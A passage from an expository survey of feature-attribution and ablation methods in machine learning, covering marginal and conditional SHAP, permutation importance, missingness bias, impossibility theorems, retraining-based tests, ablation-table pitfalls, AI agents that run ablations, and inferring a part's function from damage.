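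Marginal removal computes the relevant causal quantity, which in Pearl's notation is the average output under do(*X*ₛ = *x*ₛ). The experimenter sets the kept inputs and lets the others vary as they usually do. Conditional removal instead uses the kept values to infer the likely values of the missing ones, so it mixes a feature's own effect with the effects of features correlated with it. Observing the output of the head that copied *Z*, instead of setting it, caused the same problem in the earlier toy network.

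The issue became confusing because the original SHAP paper defined *v*(*S*) by conditional removal, while the software approximated this with marginal removal by assuming that features were independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal removal gives the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve on the approximation were making SHAP worse.

Their simulations add little to this argument. The simulations used linear models and defined a feature's true contribution as its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its mean. Marginal SHAP came closer to this figure than conditional SHAP did. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value equals that product, so the choice of standard determined the result in advance.

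### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal creates unrealistic inputs. In the example, it often combines a high *x*₁ with a low *x*₂, which almost never occurs in the data. This is harmless for *f* = *x*₁, but a complicated model may give arbitrary outputs for combinations absent from its training data. Conditional removal avoids such combinations. Covert and colleagues also argue that conditional removal is the only removal method consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

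The drawback is having to estimate how the features depend on one another. *RelShap* (2026) warns that the estimate may be wrong and introduce dependencies that the data do not have. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both kinds of removal raise serious issues.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) defend both marginal and conditional Shapley values, for different purposes. An applicant refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model responds to. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on LendingClub loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score and set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost inevitable,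 because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average changes them by exactly its marginal Shapley value. But the result shows why crediting *x*₂ would mislead an applicant, who could change *x*₂ without affecting the decision.

A biologist who wants to know which genes affect a drug's action has little interest in any particular model. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Ranking genes by conditional removal recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal removal, and both did better than chance. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group. If it keeps the wrong one, marginal removal gives the true gene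 a score of zero, while conditional removal still gives it some credit.

Conditional scores can also show that a model relies indirectly on a feature it never receives. Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years in health-survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it got a substantial score because it correlates with the inputs. The same approach could show that a model uses stand-ins for a protected characteristic. However, adding body mass index to the features being scored lowered the scores of the others, so a conditional score depends on which features the researcher includes.

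A third approach uses assumptions about how the features affect one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets the kept features by intervention and averages over the values the missing features would then take. If *x*₂ causes *x*₁ in the example, setting *x*₂ to 1 raises the average of *x*₁ to 0.9, and the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, the same as under conditional removal. If *x*₁ causes *x*₂, or a hidden third variable causes both, the scores are 1 and 0. The method therefore needs a causal diagram of the features, which researchers often do not have.

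### Current practice

Researchers have not settled on one definition of removal, but marginal removal is the most common choice, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) uses it. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) instead replaces removed features with values from the most similar training cases, to avoid implausible inputs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) uses marginal removal but checks the results against conditional removal, on the view that the right choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

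This is close to Chen and colleagues' position. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) turns that position into practical advice, recommending marginal removal for debugging and for studying a model's mechanism, and conditional removal for measuring how much a feature helps to predict the output in data like those observed. It also asks authors to state which version they computed, since at least four different quantities have been called Shapley values. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero score also depends entirely on how *v*(*S*) is defined.

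### Permutation and extrapolation

Permutation importance uses marginal removal, so it also tests models on unrealistic inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a data set that includes sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

To measure the consequences, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome from ten features:

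*y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ + 0*x*₆ + 0.5*x*₇ + 0.8*x*₈ + 1.2*x*₉ + 1.5*x*₁₀ + noise.

Every feature ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so the coefficients gave the true order of importance. Random forests and small neural networks were trained on 2,000 cases in each of 50 simulations. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When *x*₁ and *x*₂ had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance for both kinds of model ranked those two above *x*₃, *x*₄ and *x*₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above *x*₉, which has a larger one. Linear regressions still gave the correct order. The problem therefore arises when a flexible model is trained on correlated features.

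A simpler simulation, in which the outcome depended only on *x*₁, shows why *x*₂ can still look important when it is shuffled in a random forest's inputs. A forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the space of inputs into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in a box. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are strongly correlated, almost no cases combine a high *x*₁ with a low *x*₂. A box that covers this nearly empty corner has to extend to cases where both are high or to cases where both are low. Some trees therefore predict a high outcome there and others a low one, although the true outcome is high. Shuffling *x*₂ moves many cases into such corners and so changes their predictions.

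The forest responds to *x*₂ in those corners, so the score accurately measures the forest's behavior on shuffled data. But it is a misleading measure of what the forest relies on in realistic cases, much as a hidden pathway is misleading about how a network handles natural inputs.

One remedy is to redraw the feature from its conditional distribution, given the other features, instead of shuffling it. Suppose the outcome and the model's prediction both equal *x*₁, with the same correlation of 0.9 between *x*₁ and *x*₂. Shuffling *x*₁ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2, while redrawing it conditionally raises the error only to 0.38, because *x*₂ limits the values that *x*₁ can plausibly take. The conditional score measures what *x*₁ adds to the information in *x*₂, so a feature can get a low score because it is correlated with another.

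Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reach the same conclusion about ordinary shuffling and propose three replacements. One is a conditional version of permutation importance. Another uses *knockoffs*, artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. The third restricts plots of a feature's effect to combinations of feature values close to the data. In their analysis and simulations, these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

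### Missingness bias

Unrealistic inputs are an especially serious problem with images. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and compared two classifiers. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, needs a complete grid of pixels, so they painted its patches black. A small vision transformer treats each patch as a token, so they could leave patches out altogether.

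When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of each image, ResNet-50 answered "maze", "crossword puzzle", "carton" and the like far too often. It seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. They use the term *missingness bias* for errors caused by how an experimenter represents missing features, rather than by the loss of the features themselves. ResNet-50 often changed its answer even when they removed the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the image gone, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. A vision transformer usually kept its answer or switched to a related one.

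The bias also affected LIME's explanations. Jain and colleagues generated explanations with eight fill colours and compared the patches that LIME ranked highest. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed little more than random ones did. The transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were left out instead of filled with a colour, so the agreement is not evidence that the explanations were correct.

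A better test is to remove the patches that an explanation ranks highest and see how quickly the prediction changes. For ResNet-50, a random ranking changed predictions about as fast as LIME's did. For the transformer, LIME's ranking changed them fastest, followed by the ranking for a copy of the model trained from a different random start. The main comparison changes both the architecture and the method of removal, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same contrast. Transformers that skip the missing patches answered correctly, while ResNet-50 answered incorrectly.

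Such errors could be dangerous in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant regions changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An explanation based on these outputs would treat the irrelevant regions as evidence of a tumour. Sridhar and colleagues also warn of deliberate deception. For example, a lender could build a model that uses race for real applicants but switches to a harmless rule for the unnatural inputs generated by an auditor's software.

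One measure of missingness bias uses KL divergence to compare how often the model predicts each class before and after random removals. If a classifier labels half the complete scans "tumor" but only 10% of the incomplete ones, the bias is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37. This detects a systematic shift towards one class, but not every error. In this example, a model that guessed between the two labels with equal probability on incomplete scans would score zero.

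Earlier remedies fill the gaps with realistic content, retrain the model on incomplete inputs, or change its architecture. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits *z* with *Wz* + *b*, where *W* is a matrix and *b* a vector. For two classes, these contain only six numbers. They fit *W* and *b* so that the corrected prediction on an incomplete input is as close as possible to the original prediction on the complete one. In tests on medical images, questions and tables, MCal consistently reduced the bias and often did as well as remedies that require more computation. They conclude that much of the bias is a superficial distortion of the outputs.

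MCal's correction learns to reproduce the model's original answer, even for training examples in which the removal deleted the evidence for that answer. The correction may therefore cancel part of the real effect of losing information, which is what the experimenter wanted to measure.

### The impossibility theorems

Even a correctly computed score may not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two common inferences from SHAP scores are not valid in general: that a positive score means increasing the feature would increase the output, and that a score of zero means the feature has no effect.

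Suppose two models each have one feature, which equals 1, and SHAP compares it with a baseline value of 0. Model A is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Model B is *f*(*x*) = 3*x* up to *x* = 0.5 and *f*(*x*) = 2 − *x* after that. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so the feature's score is 1 in both. But a small increase in the feature from 1 raises model A's output and lowers model B's.

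The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense when features are correlated, so the theorem does not cover it. But in the model *f* = *x*₁, the function of *x*₂ is always zero and *x*₂ still scores 0.45, so this exemption does not help someone who wants to know what the model responds to.

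The theorem also has several conditions:

- The question is about how the output changes as a feature varies within some range around its actual value.
- The feature can take a continuous range of values, and the baseline includes some that lie outside the range in question.
- The model could be any member of a rich class, which includes functions with any behaviour near the input and a few straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.
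- The user has only the scores to go on, and wants a guarantee that holds for every model in the class.

Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. For instance, a rule that guarantees an 80% chance of recognizing a feature that affects the output can guarantee at most a 20% chance of recognizing one that does not. The proof generalizes the example of models A and B. However two models behave near the input, one can adjust their outputs further from it so that they get identical scores.

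Scores could still work well for ordinary models despite a worst-case theorem, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They checked the answers by varying each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, such as the gradient (the slope of the output with respect to a feature), sometimes did much better. On images, no method did much better than chance.

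The result is better for one family of very simple models, *f*(*x*) = *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign of the score is wrong more than a quarter of the time but less than half.

SHAP compares an input with a baseline that may be far away, while many users want to know about small changes near the input. This mismatch doesn't mean that SHAP calculates the wrong number. The loan example worked because a logistic regression's log odds have the same slope everywhere, so the comparison with the average also gives the direction of small changes.

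Bilodeau and colleagues suggest stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. In their example, a user wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the classification of an X-ray. If the model's output cannot change faster than its input, about 20,000 runs give no false alarms and at least a 90% chance of detecting an output change of more than 1% when the pixels change by up to 5%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that must vary together, so the approach suits narrow questions.

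### From the model to the world

*Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *model audit* from *scientific inference*. An auditor may care how a model treats impossible combinations of features, because its behaviour there could reveal a fault. Scientists often want to learn about the world that the model describes, and for that they need results that correspond to something in the world.

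Their example is a researcher who wants to know how pupils' mathematics grades relate to their Portuguese grades. She has data from Portuguese schools and a neural network that predicts mathematics grades from all the pupils' recorded attributes. Freiesleben and colleagues propose five steps:

1. State the question mathematically. Here it is the average mathematics grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade.
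2. Check that the best possible predictor could answer it. A predictor with the smallest possible squared error would output the average mathematics grade for every combination of attributes. Averaging its outputs over the pupils who share a Portuguese grade would therefore give the exact answer.
3. Define a calculation that does this for any model, and gives nearly the right answer if the model is nearly the best one.
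4. Estimate the result from the available data.
5. Estimate the uncertainty, both from the difference between the actual model and the best one and from the limited data used for the averages.

The averaging in the second step conditionally removes every attribute except the Portuguese grade. Marginal removal would instead combine that grade with the other attributes of randomly chosen pupils, and the result would not describe any real group.

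The researcher could be confident about the relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, on a scale from 0 to 20. Few pupils had grades outside that range, and the estimates there were very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty came from the model, not from the averaging. All of these estimates assume that the training method finds the best predictor on average, which she cannot test.

A feature's effect on a model is evidence about the world only if the model predicts well and the method of removal accounts for how the features are related. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) applies the first condition to older statistics, in which researchers drew conclusions from the coefficients of linear models without checking that the models fitted the data.

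Even when both conditions are met, the result is only an association. Suppose the outcome is exactly *x*₁ and the model has learned this perfectly. When only *x*₂ = 1 is kept, conditional removal gives 0.9, the true average outcome among cases where *x*₂ is 1. Marginal removal gives 0, which correctly reflects that the model does not use *x*₂. Neither number shows what would happen if someone changed *x*₂ in the world. Raising *x*₂ would raise the outcome if *x*₂ causes *x*₁, but would have no effect if *x*₁ causes *x*₂. The model and the data are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires causal assumptions or a real-world experiment.

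## Removing something and training the model again

SHAP and permutation importance keep the trained model fixed, so they measure what that model depends on. As the DETR experiments showed, this is different from how well a new model could do if it were trained without the removed part or input.

Suppose two columns of a dataset, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are identical, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals *x*₁. Many linear models then predict the outcome perfectly, because they can divide a total weight of 1 between the two columns in any way. The table gives the mean squared error of three such models after an experimenter either sets *x*₁ to its mean of 0 or refits the model without *x*₁.

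| Model | Intact | *x*₁ set to 0 | Refitted without *x*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1, so after the ablation the third model's error is nine times that of a model with no inputs. Refitting does not increase the error in any row, because the new model uses *x*₂ instead. The last column depends only on the data and the fitting method, not on the original model.

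Both questions have practical uses. A hospital deciding whether to keep paying for a blood test should ask how well a new model could predict without it. A regulator who wants to know whether a lender's current model uses postcodes has to test that model.

### Leave-one-covariate-out

Lei and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, based a measure of importance on refitting. They call it *leave-one-covariate-out*, or LOCO, a covariate being an input feature. The researcher splits the data in half and uses the first half to fit two models by the same method, *f* with all the features and *f*₋ⱼ without feature *j*. For each case in the second half, the increase in error is

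Δⱼ = |*y* − *f*₋ⱼ(*x*)| − |*y* − *f*(*x*)|.

The mean or median of these increases measures the feature's importance. Standard tests can show whether that value is above zero, with almost no assumptions about how the outcome depends on the features.

In one simulation, Lei and colleagues generated 200 cases with 500 features, of which only five affected the outcome. A lasso fitted to half the cases kept 17 features, the five real ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They refitted the lasso without each of the 17 in turn, choosing the penalty strength again each time. The confidence intervals for the five real features were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero. This was an easy test, because the features were independent and none could replace another.

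*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out that LOCO with squared error instead of absolute error is closely related to *R*², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. In the earlier example, the outcome equals *x*₁, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Without *x*₁, the best prediction is 0.9*x*₂, which has an error of 0.19, so *R*² falls from 1 to 0.81. Redrawing *x*₁ conditionally in the fixed model raised the error by 0.38, twice as much, because the fixed model's output follows a randomly drawn value of *x*₁, while the refitted model predicts the average of the plausible values.

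Two features that are exact copies of each other both get a LOCO score of zero, however important the information they share. *iLOCO* (2025) addresses this by also leaving out pairs of features. Removing both copies raises the squared error from 0 to 1. To avoid training a new model for every pair, the method fits many small models to random subsets of the cases and features, then averages those that lack both features.

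LOCO's tests also apply only to the two models fitted to one half of the data. A different split could give a different answer, and so could a different random initialization if the model is a neural network.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, used retraining to test methods that rank the pixels of an image by importance. Their procedure, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), works as follows:

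1. Train a classifier, and use the method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do this five times, and compare the average accuracy with the result of removing random pixels. A good ranking should lower accuracy more.

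Retraining adapts the classifier to images with missing pixels. When Hooker and colleagues removed a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from a lack of information in the remaining pixels.

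Hooker and colleagues found that three popular ranking methods did worse than random removal on all three image collections they tried. The methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, which is a modified gradient. They also did no better than an edge detector, which uses no information about the classifier. Averaging 15 noisy copies of a ranking method's scores (SmoothGrad) did not help. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, or by VarGrad, which takes their variance, lowered accuracy far more than random removal.

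Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained classifier is not the one the rankings describe. They argue that if accuracy falls, the original classifier very probably used the missing pixels, and that if it does not fall, the pixels may have been unused or redundant. Redundancy is a serious problem for the test. For the model *f* = *x*₁, the correct ranking puts *x*₁ first, but if another input duplicates *x*₁, removing *x*₁ and retraining does not lower accuracy, so this ranking scores no higher on ROAR than the reverse one. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing several levels of removal, since accuracy will drop once every copy is gone. This can show that copies exist, but not which of them the original model used.

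### Information in the shape of the gap

Retraining also lets the new classifier learn from the pattern of missing pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) noted in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, gave the example of a classifier that has to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good ranking puts first removes the object, but the new classifier can infer the answer from the position of the gap. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good ranking a bad score.

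They express the problem as an equation about information, where the *mask* is the map of which pixels are missing:

information about the class in the altered image = what the remaining pixels add to the mask + what the mask contains − what the mask contains but the altered image hides.

If left and right are equally common, the class carries one bit of information. Suppose the ranking removes the whole object and nothing else in the image depends on its position. A flat grey fill leaves the mask visible, so the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the fill blends in perfectly, the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

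To measure the leak on real images, Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They then replaced the flat fill with one that estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours and adds a little noise. This made the results more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should rank methods in the same order as removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings of eight methods was −0.01 with the flat fill and 0.61 with the new one.

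The new fill also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first, and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues therefore proposed *remove and debias* (ROAD), which skips retraining and takes about 1% of the computing time. It also tests the original classifier, which the pixel rankings are meant to explain.

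The shape of the mask can still determine the result. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels but 28% when they removed one random rectangle, although neither choice used any information about the classifier. They then blurred the importance maps of several methods, which makes the masks more like solid blocks. Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Mask shape may therefore explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues observed that both tend to remove whole objects.

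### Ablation tables and tuning

Ablation tables usually depend on retraining too, whether the researcher removes a module, a loss term or a data source. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that authors often propose many changes without such a table, when sometimes a single change produces the whole improvement. Even with a table, readers can attribute an improvement to the wrong cause, most simply because of the choice of settings. In this invented example, a researcher trains a system with and without a module at two learning rates.

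| Version | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the module | 80 | 77 |
| Without the module | 74 | 79 |

Tuning the learning rate only for the full system can exaggerate a module's contribution. For example, removing the module might lower the score by 6 points if the ablated system keeps the full system's learning rate, but by only 1 point if each version is trained with its own best rate.

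Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, found that uneven tuning had probably misled researchers about which designs were best. They used *perplexity* to compare the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a network designed by an automated search. A perplexity of 60 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it had to guess among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better. The table gives results on a standard collection of text for models with 24 to 28 million parameters.

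| Design | Earlier published result | After Melis and colleagues' tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Automatically designed network | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, went from last to first. Melis and colleagues think this is most likely because the developers of the highway network had already tuned it more thoroughly than anyone had tuned the LSTM. Settings alone can make a large difference. On a second collection of text, a small LSTM had a perplexity of 83.2 with settings tuned for the first collection and 69.1 with settings tuned for the second.

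Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, retested many published changes to the transformer in one codebase, deliberately keeping the settings fixed. They found that most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that helped were minor (such as a different activation function), made the model larger or slower, or had first been developed in the same codebase.

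The fixed settings could have put the modified models at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues checked this for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 of these still underperformed. Fixed settings do show whether a change helps people who add it to a working recipe and tune nothing else. But they give an advantage to the version they came from, which was the standard transformer in Narang and colleagues' comparison and is the proposed system in a typical ablation table.

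### Random seeds and selective reporting

Two training runs with identical settings give different scores if they start from different random seeds. Melis and colleagues found that this variation was about 0.4 points of perplexity and treated a gap of 1.0 as reliable. Many ablation tables contain only one run per row.

Zhao and colleagues tested 19 transformer modifications, mostly newer than those in Narang and colleagues' study, in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Three runs of the unmodified model averaged 48.3% on 12 benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Six modifications beat that average by more than two standard deviations. But 19 independent tests at the 5% level have a 1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62% chance of at least one false alarm. Only two gains remained significant after correcting for this, and one of those modifications failed to train in a model with 3 billion parameters.

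The evidence for the other one, Softpick, is weaker than it appears from the corrected result, because the correction treats a standard deviation estimated from three runs as exact. A test that compares three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs gives a *p*-value of 0.0053, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/19 ≈ 0.0026. But some gains that looked like noise may be real. Seven modifications that scored above the baseline in the smaller model also beat it in the larger one, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, though Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once.

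The apparent effect of a change also depends on the measure. One replacement for the softmax in the attention layers raised the prediction error on held-out text by only 2.4% but lowered benchmark accuracy by 16 points.

Noise becomes more misleading when researchers choose which removals to report. If ten parts have no effect, removing them one at a time will appear to hurt performance in about five cases, and a table of only those cases will make all five parts look useful. Hütten and colleagues observe that researchers often run ablations to justify a design after the fact, which suggests that they have a reason to report selectively, even if they don't intend to.

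### Size and interactions

Removing a module usually makes the model smaller, and removing a source of data leaves less to train on. Either reduction may lower the score, regardless of what the module computed or the data contained. Melis and colleagues therefore gave every design the same number of parameters. Narang and colleagues kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly constant, because some designs cannot match the baseline on both. For example, a mixture-of-experts model has many more parameters than an ordinary transformer but uses only some of them for each token.

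The effect of a removal can also depend on what else is in the system. When Melis and colleagues removed one form of dropout, perplexity rose by 1.6 in a one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters and by 6.2 in a four-layer one with 24 million. Changing another part of the system can even reverse the effect. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches scientific documents. One option, binary counts, records whether a word occurs in a document but not how often. Another, damping, reduces the influence of high counts. The table gives the quality of the search results on a scale from 0 to 1.

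| Counts | Without damping | With damping |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Binary | 0.544 | 0.544 |

Binary counts improve the search without damping but make it worse with damping. If the full system uses both, a standard ablation table would show that removing damping changes nothing, even though the best version uses damping with raw counts. In a table that adds the options one at a time, binary counts would appear to account for all the improvement if added first, and to make the search worse if added second.

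Ning and colleagues ran every combination of four or six options on 30 data sources. In 20 of those sources, at least one option helped in one combination and hurt in another, each time by more than 5% of the range of scores. The programs were small, such as logistic regressions and image filters, so these reversals may be more or less common in large neural networks.

### AI agents that plan and run ablations

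Language models can now plan ablations and carry them out. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests planning with 230 ablations from published papers, of which 41% remove something and 59% modify something. A second part uses ablations that reviewers asked for. From 2023 to 2025, nearly half of the submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had at least one review that mentioned ablations. *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. Human experts designed much better ablations than the models of the time, such as o4-mini, and automated graders often disagreed with human graders.

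Those models are now well out of date. A more lasting problem is that a planner can score well by proposing the ablations authors usually run, even if the resulting table would have all the faults described above.

More recent agents also run the experiments. *AblateCell* (2026) describes an agent that reproduces a published model of cell biology and then ablates it. The paper compares the agent with six human experts, who had two hours per task. In *DAGLoop*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made ablation part of the search for better methods. Their agent draws a graph that links each design decision to a test and to the other decisions it depends on. It compares versions with and without a decision while keeping the others it requires, then uses the result to choose whether to keep the decision, revise it or plan another test. The approach substantially improved performance on dozens of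 research tasks.

Other automated systems keep the changes that raise a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, which repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer. Such a search can find a good recipe without showing which parts of it matter. Ning and colleagues measured the difference between finding the best combination of options and estimating each option's effect. They provided the scores with all options off and all options on, allowed a limited number of further experiments, and required a prediction for every combination. On 22 tasks with four options each, a simple regression with eight further experiments found the best combination in 15, but in 13 of those 15 its estimate of at least one option's effect was off by more than 10% of the range of scores.

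Agents also have to interpret other people's tables. In one task from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of tests for AI agents, they receive a draft table in which accuracy is 61.2 for the baseline, 66.2 with module A, 67.2 with A and B, and 67.7 with A, B and C. The table is meant to show that A helps most, but it cannot show what B or C would add without A. In another task, agents receive 150 experiment logs and have to identify which configurations are missing and whether the authors left them out to favour their claims. According to the paper, agents often accept reported results without checking for such omissions.

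### Designing the experiment

For a fair comparison, researchers give every version the same number of tuning trials, choose the settings on validation data, and retrain each version with several new seeds. The new runs are necessary because tuning selects runs that did well partly by chance. In Melis and colleagues' experiments, the best tuning run had a validation perplexity about one standard deviation lower than the average of reruns with the same settings.

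The ablated version also needs a control for size. The researcher can replace a module with ordinary layers that have as many parameters, or replace a data source with the same amount of other data. If the score still falls, the loss of size cannot explain the drop.

Measuring interactions requires a *factorial* design, which trains every combination of the ingredients. This design can also give more precise estimates than a standard table. Suppose a system has three ingredients, the budget allows 16 final runs, and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ. A standard table compares the full system with three versions that each lack one ingredient, so each of the four versions gets four runs. The standard error of the difference between two versions is σ√(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 0.71σ. A factorial design has eight combinations with two runs each. Each ingredient is present in eight runs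 and absent from the other eight, so comparing the two groups gives its average effect with a standard error of σ√(1/8 + 1/8) = 0.5σ.

Reports should include more than the average effect. In the search program, binary counts have an average effect of about +0.04, but adding them to the best version makes it worse. The factorial design shows this too, but comparisons between individual combinations are less precise because each combination has only two runs.

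A full factorial experiment on a large model is rarely practical, because each of the many combinations needs its own tuning. Researchers can instead run it on a small model and repeat the most important removals at full size. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that findings from the small model carry over only in part. Every modification that finished training when they retested it at 3 billion parameters had an effect in the same direction as at 1.2 billion. But the order of the improvements changed, and three of the 13 configurations they tried failed to train.

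## Inferring a part's function from the damage its removal causes

Even a perfectly executed ablation shows only that behaviour B fails without part X. A behaviour can depend on a part for many reasons. For example, a lamp goes out when someone removes its fuse, although the fuse does not produce the light. The finding alone therefore does not establish that X does B, or that B is X's function, though many researchers go on to say so.

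### A radio and a microprocessor

The psychologist Richard Gregory gave the best-known example in a 1961 essay, "The Brain as an Engineering Problem". Removing any one of several resistors from a radio may make it howl, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. Gregory pointed out that neurophysiologists in a comparable position had proposed "suppressor regions" in the brain.

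A simple model shows the mistake. Suppose some of an amplifier's output leaks back into its input, and each trip around this loop multiplies the signal by *g*. An input of 1 then produces 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. With the resistor in place, *g* is 0.5 and the output is 2. Removing the resistor raises *g* to 1.1, so the signal grows with every trip and the loudspeaker howls. The resistor's job in this radio is to set the amplification, and the rest of the radio howls when the amplification is too high.

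Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip used in early home computers and game consoles, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed the chip's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two of the games.

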